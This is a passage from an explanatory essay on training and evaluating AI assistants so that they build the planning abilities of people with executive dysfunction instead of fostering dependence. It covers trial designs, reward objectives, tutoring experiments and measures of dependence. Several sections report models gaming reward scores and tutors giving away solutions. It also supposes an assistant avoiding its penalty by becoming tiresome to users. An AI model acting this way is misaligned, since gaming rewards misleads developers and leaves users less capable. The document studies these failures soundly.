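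A trial could test whether self-monitoring affects which assistant designs help. Researchers would randomly give people with executive dysfunction one of three versions of the same assistant. The first would write a full plan on request, the second would also give feedback on how the person had used it, and the third would show a plan only after the person had attempted one. At the start, participants would plan an errand alone and estimate how many steps they had got right. The gap between that estimate and the true number would roughly measure self-monitoring. Some weeks later, everyone would plan unfamiliar errands without the assistant. If the worry about feedback is justified, feedback should help people who judged themselves accurately and do little for the rest, while waiting for an attempt should help both groups.

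Such a trial would have to be large. Maier and colleagues calculated that they needed 139 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a benefit that is 0.3 standard deviations larger in one half of the participants than in the other takes roughly four times as many, or about 556 per group. A trial with three groups would therefore need more than ten times as many people as the NeuroPage trial had.

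A smaller study could let each person use all three versions on different kinds of errand, much as Gorgan tried several treatments on each child's household tasks. What people learned with one version might carry over to the others, so the researchers would have to vary the order. They could also use the assistant's records to check whether people asked for less help on the next errand after seeing the feedback. If people didn't, the researchers would know within weeks that the feedback was unlikely to protect their planning.

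## How could a language model be trained to build its user's ability?

Developers could reward a language model for what its user can later do alone, rather than for how good each reply looks. Researchers have tried this. In one project, a model learned to give simulated pupils fewer answers, but it also stopped asking them to work alone, which fading requires. In another, software designed to teach online participants taught them no more than ordinary AI advice did.

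### What a rating leaves out

Companies first train a language model on a large amount of text, and then on people's opinions of its replies. The second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. They then adjust the language model until the reward model gives its replies high scores.

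Suppose a rater compares two replies to the woman whose blood pressure tablets are running out. One gives her a complete plan, and the other asks what the surgery needs from her. The rater will probably choose the plan, because it is clear and solves her problem. Nobody checks a month later whether she can plan her next errand, so the reward model's training data doesn't include that outcome.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) attributes this weakness to timing. People give feedback during the conversation, so training favours replies they approve of immediately. According to *Position* (2026), such ratings reward replies that feel supportive in the moment, even at the expense of longer-term results. The reward model also only approximates what people want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how an assistant can keep improving its score without making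 users any more satisfied.

People rate an assistant differently once they know how its advice turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), people consulted an AI assistant about a purchase, rated it immediately, and rated it again after learning how the purchase had turned out. A model trained on immediate feedback got a slightly higher first rating, 3.74, but satisfaction then dropped sharply. A model trained with simulated outcomes averaged 3.71 on the second rating, significantly higher than the other model's. However, these ratings don't measure whether users can plan on their own. Someone whose assistant has planned every errand for a year may be very satisfied with it and still be unable to plan one alone.

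Some long-term targets could even reward dependence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on real users' reactions, which increased positive feedback but also gave the model ways to game the score. It proposes retention, engagement and trust as future targets. Users who can't manage without the assistant would keep using it, which would raise retention.

### An objective with three terms

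A better objective could score each reply like this:

score = task completed now − cost of help + w × later unaided performance

The cost of help is a small penalty for doing part of the task for the person, and w is the weight on what she can do alone later. The table applies the formula, using invented numbers, to three possible replies to the woman with the tablets.

| Reply | Chance she books the check this week | Cost of help | Chance she can plan a similar errand alone next month | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
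|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.85** | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| Partial plan | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.20** | 2.00 |
| Question | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.08 | **2.08** |

The full plan scores highest if w is below 0.5, the partial plan if w is between 0.5 and 2.2, and the question if w is above 2.2. With ordinary ratings, w is close to zero, so the full plan scores highest.

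Sometimes the full plan scores highest under this objective. If the woman has one day of tablets left, completing the task matters far more. With ten times the weight on the first term, the full plan scores highest until w reaches 9.5. If she could learn nothing from any of the replies, her chance of planning alone next month would be the same in all three rows, so the full plan would score highest for any w. Under this objective, R.P., who needed her pager every day, would keep her reminders.

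### When teaching is worth the mistakes

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically when an adviser should accept mistakes now so that a person learns. In its example, a doctor can use three tests but badly overestimates the importance of the most informative one. Software chooses which tests to use, and the doctor interprets the results.

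If the software leaves out the misunderstood test, the doctor's average squared error for the first patient is 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 with all three tests. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true importance after using it once. The error for each later patient is then zero with all three tests and 0.09 without the misunderstood one. After two patients, leaving the test out still gives a lower total error, 0.1825 against 0.2525. After three patients, its total rises to 0.2725, so including the test to teach the doctor is better.

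The more slowly a person learns, the more weight an assistant must give to future rounds for teaching to be worthwhile. In another example from Noti and colleagues, the software can recommend either of two tests, and their formula gives the minimum weight at which it should recommend the one the person misunderstands. If the person corrects the misunderstanding after one attempt, each round must count at least 61 per cent as much as the one before. If 90 per cent of the misunderstanding remains after each attempt, the minimum rises to 89 per cent. A developer who tuned an assistant to average users could therefore cause it to stop teaching people with executive dysfunction, even though they would have learned eventually.

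Noti and colleagues also prove that the software can always achieve the best possible result by recommending the same tests every time. Help never needs to fade in their model because the doctor always has the software and only aided decisions count towards the error. An objective for an assistant that is meant to fade has to include unaided performance explicitly.

### Tutors trained on simulated pupils

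Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained tutors with objectives of this kind in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025). One language model acted as the tutor and another as the pupil. The tutor held eight conversations about each mathematics problem. After each conversation, the pupil tried the problem again several times, and a third model judged whether the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful. The tutor's reward was the pupil's share of correct answers, minus a penalty, λ, if the third model found either fault.

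| Training | Rise in the pupil's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Reward only for the judge's approval | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. The pupil's large gain in that row is weak evidence of learning, because the pupil retook the same problem while it could still see the tutor's words, so it could copy the answer.

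*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) made the test harder. The pupil had to solve a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It could see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's. The tutor also received a fixed penalty if it made a factual error or gave away the solution. After training, the largest tutor closed about 29 per cent of the gap between the pupil's starting score and a perfect one, compared with 22 per cent before.

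Without the penalty, the smallest tutor's pupil gained almost as much, but the tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations instead of 31 per cent. Giving away the answer no longer helped the pupil on the test, but it didn't hurt either, so training did not discourage it. An assistant might likewise keep writing full plans even if its developers rewarded the user's later unaided performance, unless they also penalised the help.

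Training reduced the share of the tutor's moves that supplied answers from 15.5 to 2.2 per cent, and raised the share that asked the pupil to justify a step from 9 to 22 per cent. But the tutor also stopped asking the pupil to work independently. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of independent work appear over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one. Their method therefore trained the tutor not to fade its help. To reward fading, developers would probably have to train the tutor on a series of tasks, the last of which the pupil does unaided.

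### Learning from records of real people

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) worked with people instead of simulations. Offline reinforcement learning trains software on records of past decisions, so it doesn't have to experiment on users while it learns.

Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The software could offer no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. To collect the records, the researchers first gave 142 people a random mixture of these. The software then learned which kind of help to offer in which situation, using this reward:

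reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

The software optimized only for correct decisions in the present when λ was 0, and only for learning when λ was 1. The researchers tested both versions in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

People who used the version that aimed for correct decisions chose better than people who always got a recommendation with an explanation. This was partly because it withheld wrong advice, but the researchers had given the software information about which advice was wrong, and a real assistant wouldn't have that information.

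People learned no more from the version designed for learning than from always getting a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, people who don't much enjoy hard thinking did learn more from it than from the version designed for accuracy, but the second, larger experiment found no such difference. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be partly because they had cut the practice questions from 21 to 15. A session in the second experiment typically took about 14 minutes, so people were tested within minutes of practicing.

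The records also showed a problem with help on request. People who don't enjoy hard thinking pressed the button only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others. The chess players in the trial by Poulidis and colleagues asked for too much help, but someone who has trouble starting things might not ask for the help they need.

### Why next month is hard to train for

Waiting a month for each result makes the tutors' training method impractical with real people. One pass through the 10,000 problems in Dinucu-Jianu's training set takes 80,000 conversations, and no clinic has enough patients to run a test a month after each conversation. Even with enough patients, a single result at the end of the month wouldn't show which of the assistant's many messages had helped. Developers could use another model to judge the month's record, but *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites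 research in which such judges became much less accurate as the records grew longer.

Simulated people respond immediately, but they don't learn as people do. The pupil in the Zurich experiments was a fixed model that kept nothing after the conversation ended, so it could not practise or forget. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports difficulty in making simulated students follow even the power law of practice, by which people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The Zurich pupil's gains were also a poor measure of teaching quality. Two untuned or older tutors that gave away the answer in 83 and 93 per cent of conversations still produced about half the gain of the best tutor, largely because the pupil learned from its own attempts.

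Better simulations of users may help. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that a chess tutor taught people better when its reward came from a simulator trained to behave like students than when GPT-5.4 played the student. *PEARL* (2026) separates what a simulated student understands from what the student decides to do. A simulator of executive dysfunction would need a similar separation, because a person can know what to do and still not start, as R.P. did. A language model playing a student always replies on its turn, so an assistant trained with it would never encounter a user who doesn't start.

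An assistant also has to remember its user, but a language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it stores a record and supplies it again. Without a record of earlier prompts, the assistant couldn't tell whether the woman needed less help with her fifth prescription than with her fourth. Training gives models little practice at using such a history. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) points out that assistants learn from fairly short interactions and can fail in longer ones, for instance after a user has corrected them repeatedly.

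Because later performance is hard to observe, developers may want to reward something easier to count, such as how rarely the assistant gives answers. But giving fewer answers doesn't guarantee that the user learns more. In the last row of the tutoring table, the tutor trained only to score well with the judge gave away very few solutions, yet the pupil improved less with it than with the untrained tutor.

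The three-term objective can fail in the same way if the penalty for helping is too high. If the penalties in the invented example were 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10, the partial plan would score highest even with w at zero. The woman would be less likely to book her check, and the assistant would earn its reward whether or not she had learned anything. An assistant could also reduce its penalty by being so tiresome that she stopped asking for help.

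### What developers write about dependence

Anthropic trains Claude using a public constitution. The version published in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The constitution asks Claude to respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, discouraging replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

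Under Anthropic's rule, the woman could get help learning to plan by saying she wants to learn. But a person with poor insight may never say so, and Claude has little reason to infer it from a single request about tablets.

### Tests that score replies

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how models behave, which written rules don't show. It covered 25 models and six kinds of behaviour, with 500 invented requests for each kind. In the test of whether a model encourages learning, a simulated user, usually a student, asked for guidance but not the answer. Another model marked each reply out of ten, taking off seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

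The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5 per cent. Claude 4.1 Opus did best with 62.0 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 42.9 per cent. The typical reply explained the problem in detail and then gave the answer, although the user had asked not to be told it.

Good behaviour can also disappear in a new version of a model. When users asked them to become a partner or fill another close role, the Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for keeping their distance, but the Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24 per cent. If the same happened with planning help, a user who had progressed to receiving only an alert might start getting full plans again after an update.

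Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support from language models in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. Their Cognitive Atrophy Bench contains 42,230 replies that five models wrote to clients' messages from real counselling conversations. Trained clinical reviewers scored some of the replies for signs that a model was taking over the client's thinking, such as telling clients what to do or solving their problems for them.

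The overall risk index runs from 0 to 1. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single replies and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations. Only a quarter of the index covers patterns that could directly foster dependence. On that part, even the lowest-scoring model, Claude, scored 0.80 on single replies and 0.59 in longer conversations. All five models asked fewer open questions as conversations went on. They responded to signs of danger but adapted little when a client wanted someone to fix the problem.

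Neither benchmark measures what happens to people. The clients had written their messages to human counsellors, so they never saw the models' replies. In *When AI helps too much*, Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) stress that they measure patterns in replies and don't claim that a conversation causes harm. A reply that scores badly may still teach something. In the writing experiments by Lira and colleagues, people learned more from seeing a finished letter than from practising alone, but a model that supplied the letter would lose seven points on HumanAgencyBench.

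Low scores for dependence would also be a poor training target for people with executive dysfunction. R.P.'s pager messages, such as "Bath time", were very directive, and they got her started. A model trained to avoid directive replies might instead ask her how she felt about having a bath. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use their scores as targets, and call for tests that span several sessions.

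## How can dependence be measured over time?

Researchers have to test people to find out whether they have become dependent on an assistant, because benchmarks score only the model's replies. This requires measuring how well a person plans alone after months with the assistant, and estimating how well they would have planned if they had never had it. The amount of use and the gap between aided and unaided performance are easier to measure, but both can be misleading.

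### Why use and the aided gap mislead

Counting how often somebody uses an assistant measures reliance, but some heavy users could manage alone. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes a group of people who relied heavily on AI tools and remembered little of what the tools had done. In four of seven survey responses, they said that they knew how to do the task but had used the tool out of habit or to save time. Five people in another group used their tools for things they did not know how to do. Light use is also hard to interpret, because two light users said they would have used the tool more if they had known what it could do.

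People also misjudge their own use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33 per cent of tasks but used it for 47 per cent. On easy tasks, they said 20 per cent but used it for 38 per cent. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of their AI use with their chat records. Using the chatbot to make decisions ranked third among the uses they reported but first in the records. Reports made straight after a short task may be more accurate. In the fraction experiments by Grace Liu and colleagues, 84 per cent of the people who said they had not used the assistant had sent it no messages.

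The gap between aided and unaided performance has a different flaw, because it depends on the aid as well as the person. Suppose a man gets 80 per cent of planning steps right with his assistant in January and 50 per cent alone. The table shows four possible outcomes by June.

| What happened by June | With the assistant | Alone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80% | 50% | 30 |
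| The assistant improved | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| He got worse at planning alone | 80% | 35% | 45 |
| He and the assistant both improved | 95% | 65% | 30 |

The gap grows by the same amount whether the assistant gets better or the man gets worse. If his own planning improves as much as the assistant's, the gap doesn't change. A software update could therefore look like growing dependence, and his progress could go unnoticed.

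### Three better quantities

Researchers can avoid this confusion by calculating three quantities and reading them together.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Change in unaided performance | unaided now − unaided before |
| Share of the aided gain kept | (unaided now − unaided before) / (aided − unaided before) |
| Difference from a comparison group | change in unaided performance − change in similar people who never had the aid |

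Repeated tests without the assistant show whether the person can do more or less alone than before. Updates to the assistant don't affect the results of these tests.

The share kept is the proportion of the improvement that remains after the aid is removed, but it depends on how good the aid was. If the man improves from 50 to 65 per cent without the aid, he has kept half of the gain from an assistant that raised him to 80 per cent, but only a third of the gain from one that raised him to 95. The share is also unreliable when the aid made little difference. If the aided gain was five points, chance variation from one week to the next could move the share from zero to 100 per cent.

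Measuring dependence, defined as a need that the help has created or prolonged, requires a comparison group. If the man's unaided performance falls while that of similar people without an assistant stays the same, the assistant has probably created a need. If his performance stays the same while theirs improves, the assistant has probably prolonged a need, which his scores alone would not reveal.

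### The pager pilot as a worked example

For example, the 1997 pilot of NeuroPage, the reminder pager, followed 15 people with brain damage who had everyday problems with memory or planning. The researchers recorded how often each person met their own daily targets before, during and after a period with the pager. On average, people met 37.1 per cent of their targets at first, 85.3 per cent with the pager and 74.7 per cent after giving it back.

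Unaided performance rose by 74.7 − 37.1 = 37.6 points. Aided performance rose by 85.3 − 37.1 = 48.2 points, so people kept about 78 per cent of that gain (37.6 / 48.2) when unaided.

The pilot had no control group, so nobody can calculate the third quantity. People may have improved because they recovered naturally, because relatives took over the reminding, or because somebody was recording whether they met their targets. Suppose similar people without a pager would have risen from 37 to 45 per cent by the middle period and to 50 per cent by the end. The pager's benefit would be 40.3 points while people had it and 24.7 points afterwards, and the share kept would fall to 61 per cent. If those similar people would have reached 80 per cent by the end, the pager would have left its users about five points worse off, even though they were doing twice as well as at the start.

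The 78 per cent is also a group average, so some people may have kept all of the benefit while others kept none. There was a similar split in the later, larger trial, where people with traumatic injuries kept the benefit on average and stroke patients lost it.

### Scoring how much help a person needs

These formulas need a measure of performance, and a pass-or-fail score misses partial progress. A woman who once needed a full plan and now needs only an alert has improved, but she would fail an unaided test both times. Occupational therapists deal with this by scoring the highest level of prompt a person needs.

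Carolyn Baum and colleagues developed the Executive Function Performance Test at Washington University. Strokengine's *Executive Function Performance Test* explains that the person cooks porridge, makes a phone call, manages medication and pays bills. Paying the bills is harder than it looks because one is due immediately, the other is due in thirty days, and the account holds five dollars too little to pay both.

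For each task, the examiner scores each of five things from 0 to 5: starting, organising the materials, ordering the steps, judgement and safety, and finishing.

| Score | Most help the person needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | An indirect spoken hint |
| 2 | A gesture |
| 3 | A direct spoken instruction |
| 4 | Physical help |
| 5 | The examiner did it for them |

The Executive Function Performance Test produces twenty scores, which add up to a total between 0 and 100. Higher totals mean the person needed more help. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Executive Function Performance Test*, a rehabilitation hospital's guide to the test, healthy people averaged 1.5 in one study, people with mild strokes 7.9 and people with moderate strokes 24.2. Somebody with a mild impairment therefore has little room to show improvement.

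A more serious problem for measuring change is that people learn from taking the test, and Shirley Ryan AbilityLab advises giving it only once. Strokengine lists no alternative version, and found no studies of whether stroke patients get consistent scores on repeated testing or whether the test detects change in them. It is better suited to describing a person at the outset than to tracking them monthly.

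Its scoring method is easier to reuse than its tasks. *Executive Function in Young Children* describes a preschool version in which children assemble a picture of a caterpillar. The examiner waits ten seconds before helping and records the number and level of prompts. The number matters because one person may need a single direct instruction and another may need one at every step, yet both would have the same highest prompt level.

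An assistant could keep such a record automatically, but the record would depend on when it helped. If it prompts too soon, a person who was about to act will seem to have needed the prompt. Human examiners also vary in how they help. The three occupational therapists in *Providing Verbal Assistance When Assessing Individuals Living with a Traumatic Brain Injury* called their help flexible, and varied its timing, method and explicitness. This flexibility is sensible in treatment, but tests months apart are comparable only if the waiting time, the wording and the order of prompts stay the same.

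It also helps to record the stage of the task at which the person needed help. A person who needs the same total amount of help as before may have learned to plan but begun to struggle with the last steps. In *When minimal assistance is not enough*, 31 of 40 older adults needed spoken help at least once during a set of everyday tasks. Therapists gave 48 per cent of this help while people were carrying out the task, and planning was the next most common stage.

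### Testing for transfer

A person who can plan a weekly shop alone after six months may have learned to plan in general, or only how to plan that particular shop. To find out which, a tester needs to set errands the person has never practised, such as returning a faulty kettle or arranging lunch for a cousin who uses a wheelchair.

The errands should require the same kinds of decision as the practised task and be about equally difficult. No two errands are exactly alike, so researchers should vary which one each person does first. If everyone returned the kettle before using the assistant and arranged the lunch afterwards, and the lunch was easier, the difference would look like progress. Including one change of circumstances, such as a closed shop, also helps.

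### Using reminders too much or too little

A person can keep their abilities and still overuse an aid. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* points out that counting reminders cannot show whether somebody uses them well, because each reminder takes effort but also makes success more likely. Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, and his colleagues designed a task that weighs that effort against the improved chance of success.

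*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) used a recent version of the task. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Some circles appear in a different colour for two seconds, which means they must go to another side of the box when their turn comes. Participants can remember this, or they can immediately move the circle next to the correct side as a reminder, much as people leave a parcel by the front door.

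A circle placed correctly from memory earns ten points. With reminders, it earns between two and nine, and the number changes from round to round. In some rounds the computer makes people use memory or reminders regardless of what they chose, which shows how accurate they are with each. The researchers then calculate:

best switching point = 10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders

reminder bias = best switching point − actual switching point

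Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets places 60 per cent of circles correctly from memory and all of them with reminders. She should choose reminders when they are worth more than six points. If she chooses them at four, her bias is two points, and she earns an average of four points per circle when her memory would have earned her six.

Most people in these experiments used too many reminders. In the first experiment, people without special training were 65 per cent accurate from memory but had expected only 47 per cent. Their average bias towards reminders was 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for a group that first practised five times, predicting their score and then hearing the result. A second experiment with 416 people confirmed the benefit and found that making predictions without feedback did not help. However, an earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert improved people's predictions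 without changing how they used reminders, so the benefit may depend on details such as the cash bonus that Ngai and Gilbert offered.

Reminder bias measures excessive reliance, which can rise or fall without a matching change in dependence. If the woman's accuracy from memory fell from 60 to 40 per cent, her best switching point would drop from six to four, and her bias would fall from two to zero even if she behaved exactly as before. Her use of reminders would look ideal because her memory had got worse. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy from memory alongside the bias.

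The task can also reveal people who use too few reminders. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* links compulsivity, a trait found across several psychiatric diagnoses, to setting fewer reminders. Overconfidence explained only part of the link. Underuse can do more harm than overuse, as in the case of R.P., who gradually stopped using her electronic organiser.

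The task has practical limits for people with executive dysfunction because it tests memory for intentions rather than planning, and weighing points against accuracy is itself demanding. Ngai and Gilbert excluded people who chose reminders more often when reminders were worth less, since this suggested they were choosing at random. Clinicians would probably see that pattern more often in people with impaired planning, and could not calculate a useful bias for those who showed it.

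### Questionnaires about AI dependence

The cheapest way to measure dependence is to ask people about it. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counted at least seven questionnaires on the subject, which have rarely been compared and share no common standard. Several borrow their questions from scales for smartphone or social media addiction. Vasiliu warns that this may be circular, since researchers who ask about symptoms of addiction will find something that looks like addiction.

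One questionnaire in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* has people rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI". The Generative AI Dependency Scale has eleven items on preoccupation with AI, its negative consequences, and discomfort without it. One item, quoted in *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, is about getting "frustrated or irritable" when AI is unavailable. Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026) explain in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* that the scale's developers left out tolerance, the need for ever larger doses in classic addiction, because getting more efficient at using AI is not the same thing.

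Alkan and colleagues define dependency as the difficulty people think they would have without AI. People may misjudge that difficulty, and even an accurate answer wouldn't show whether AI caused it. R.P. could truthfully say she would manage badly without her pager, but she would score high because of her brain injury, just as someone with poor eyesight would score high on a questionnaire about glasses.

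Ordinary users also confuse frequent use with dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) attributed dependence partly to frequent use, and those classed as dependent did report using chatbots more often. The LLM-D12 questionnaire separates practical dependence from emotional attachment. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, found no link between its scores and how much people enjoy hard thinking, and neither did *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026). Coşkun Aslan and colleagues suggest that high scores may reflect a deliberate choice to offload work rather than avoidance of thinking. If so, part of what the scale measures may be harmless.

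Poor insight causes the opposite error, because a person who hasn't noticed that they stopped planning their own meals will not report it. The questionnaire in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* also asks whether people have tried to cut down on AI without lasting success. Someone who sees no problem has never tried, and would score low. Attitudes can differ from behaviour even in people with no known impairment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61 per cent of the final rounds.

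Questionnaires can show whether a person is distressed about their use of an assistant, which no performance test can measure. A relative could answer the same questions about the person's behaviour. If their answers differ, that is a reason to test the person's planning directly.

### Ways of taking the aid away

In the simplest withdrawal test, one person goes without the aid, then uses it, then goes without it again, as R.P. did with her pager. If performance stays high after the aid is gone, the person may have learned from it or recovered naturally, and the test can't show which.

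A multiple-baseline study makes it easier to distinguish the effect of an aid from recovery by starting the aid at different times for different tasks. A therapist might introduce help with shopping in week 4, post in week 8 and outings in week 12. If each task improves only when its own help begins, recovery is an unlikely explanation, because it would be unlikely to match those start dates. The therapist can stagger the removal of help in the same way.

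Random timing makes the result more convincing. *Single Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences* describes randomizing when treatment starts and the order in which people receive it. Suppose the therapist randomly picks one of four weeks to remove the assistance for each of the three tasks, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible timetables. If the drops in performance match the chosen timetable better than any other, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 64.

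With larger groups, researchers can use randomised withdrawal. Everyone has the assistant for some months, and then a random half lose it. Suppose those who keep it get 85 per cent of planning steps right, and those who lose it get 55. The 30-point difference shows how much the assistant still helps. To find out where the need for it came from, researchers must also test similar people who never had an assistant. If this comparison group gets 40 per cent, the people who lost their assistant have kept something useful from it. If the group gets 70 per cent, the assistant has probably held its users back.

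Such a comparison group is hard to keep, because people who need help will reasonably want it. The main NeuroPage trial lost its comparison group in this way. Researchers could offer the group's members ordinary care and a later place on the programme, but would have to delay that place until after the last test.

The people who score the tests should not know who had the aid, though this is often difficult to ensure with devices. Gillespie and colleagues gave none of the three randomised trials in their review a top quality rating, because all three had only limited safeguards against assessors knowing which treatment people had received.

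Brief probes are a gentler alternative to a long withdrawal of help. Every few weeks, the assistant leaves one harmless task to the person and records how they manage. This can reveal a decline early, but it can't show whether a habit lasts. A person who knows that help will be back tomorrow may also put the task off. A withdrawal of several weeks gives habits time to fade and the person time to find a substitute, such as a list on the fridge. Testing in both the first and the last week would show which happened.

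Removing help without warning can cause harm, and it is also a poor test. Someone who expects a reminder at nine o'clock has no reason to watch the clock, so if the reminder doesn't arrive, the result reflects how much they trusted the assistant rather than how well they can plan. A tester can instead agree on a period with the person and withhold help on randomly chosen days within it. The person then knows that some days will be without help but can't prepare specially for each one. Medication, urgent appointments and anything involving fire or large sums of money should be excluded from the test.

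### Practice, recovery, decline and bad days

Repeated testing makes people better at the test. *Vision AI-Based Gamified Cognitive Prosthesis for Executive Function* describes a study in which people with dementia boiled an egg alone and then boiled another with an AI device guiding them. Because the aided attempt always came second, practice could explain part of any improvement, and tiredness could have hidden part of it. Researchers can account for these effects by varying the order, using a new errand each time and giving a comparison group the same number of tests.

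Natural recovery can make an aid look more effective than it is. Measurements taken for several weeks before the person starts using the aid show whether they are already improving. If they are, evaluators should compare later results with that trend, allowing for the fact that recovery usually slows, so a straight-line projection would overestimate how much the person would have improved without the aid.

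With a progressive illness, the error goes the other way. Suppose a woman with early dementia uses an assistant for a year and her unaided score falls from 60 to 45 per cent, while similar people without an assistant fall from 60 to 40. The assistant seems to have harmed her if we look only at her own scores, but the comparison suggests she lost slightly less than expected. Her past results can't replace the comparison group, because nobody can predict one person's decline precisely enough.

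Fatigue matters most when there are few tests. If a man takes his first test on a good morning and his last after a bad night, the difference in his scores may have nothing to do with the assistant. The tester should give every test at the same time of day and note the man's sleep and mood. Ten short tests spread over four weeks are better than one long one. The tester should keep the bad days in the results, since ordinary life includes them, and look at how widely the scores vary as well as their average.

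### A six-month protocol for one user

No trial has tested this proposed protocol. It is for the man who plans his weekly food shop with an assistant. His injury was several years ago, he wants to plan more for himself, and he has agreed to periods without help. He and his occupational therapist choose four low-risk jobs that he plans every week, each with six steps: the food shop, the household post, the cleaning and a weekend outing. They draw two at random, the shop and the outing, for the assistant to help with. He plans the post and the cleaning without the assistant throughout, as a comparison.

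| Weeks | What the assistant does | What the therapist records |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Gives no help with any of the four jobs | Steps he gets right alone, and one unfamiliar errand |
| 5–8 | Gives full help with the shop and the outing | Steps right with help |
| 9–20 | Fades its help according to his results, with one unaided probe every three weeks | Highest prompt level, number of prompts, and steps right in each probe |
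| 21–24 | Gives no help with any of the four jobs | Steps right alone, and a different unfamiliar errand |
| 25–26 | Restores whatever help he wants | His own view, and that of a relative |

Before each probe, he predicts how many steps he will get right, and afterwards he hears the result. Comparing the two shows how well he judges his own performance, and the feedback may improve his judgement. The wording of the prompts stays the same throughout. If the developer updates the assistant, the therapist notes the date. His medication reminders continue for all 26 weeks.

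The test ends early for a job if he asks, if he becomes distressed, or if a mistake could do serious harm. Help also returns if he gets at most one of six steps right two weeks in a row. If he had an even chance of getting each step right, this would happen in only about one in 84 pairs of weeks. The therapist records an early stop as a failed withdrawal and keeps the results.

At the end, the therapist calculates the three quantities. In each pattern below, the man started at 50 per cent on all four jobs and reached 90 per cent with the assistant.

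| Pattern | Helped jobs, alone at the end | Other jobs at the end | Change in unaided performance | Share of gain kept | Difference from other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has taken over | 85% | 55% | +35 | 88% | +30 |
| He still needs the aid | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| The aid has held him back | 50% | 80% | 0 | 0% | −30 |

In the first pattern, he now plans the jobs the assistant helped with much better on his own than he did before, while his planning of the other jobs has hardly changed. He has probably learned something from the assistant's help. The unfamiliar errands show whether he can use it elsewhere, and another test three months later would show whether it lasts.

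In the second, he does well with the assistant and returns to his original level without it. He needs the assistant, but there is no sign that using it caused that need.

The third looks identical if the therapist considers only the helped jobs. But he has learned to plan the post and the cleaning, which he did himself, and has made no progress on the jobs the assistant planned with him. This suggests the kind of dependence that help sustains. The next step would be to restore help at a lower prompt level, leave more of the plan to him and repeat the test.

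These results need cautious reading because each four-week period gives only 48 steps for the two helped jobs and 48 for the other two. With success rates around 50 per cent, luck alone can change his unaided performance by about 20 points, and the difference between the two pairs of jobs by about 28. The true margins are wider, because a bad week affects many steps at once. Changes within these margins should count as unclear.

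The comparison jobs are also an imperfect substitute for a control group. If he applies what he learned from the shop to the post, both will improve and comparing them will hide the benefit. The post may also be easier to learn. There are six ways to choose two jobs out of four, so chance alone would produce the clearest possible result for one man one time in six. The probability of chance producing that result in the same direction for three users is 1 in 216. One user's results can guide his own support, but researchers would have to repeat the protocol with many people before drawing conclusions about the assistant.

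## When should support stay, and who should decide?

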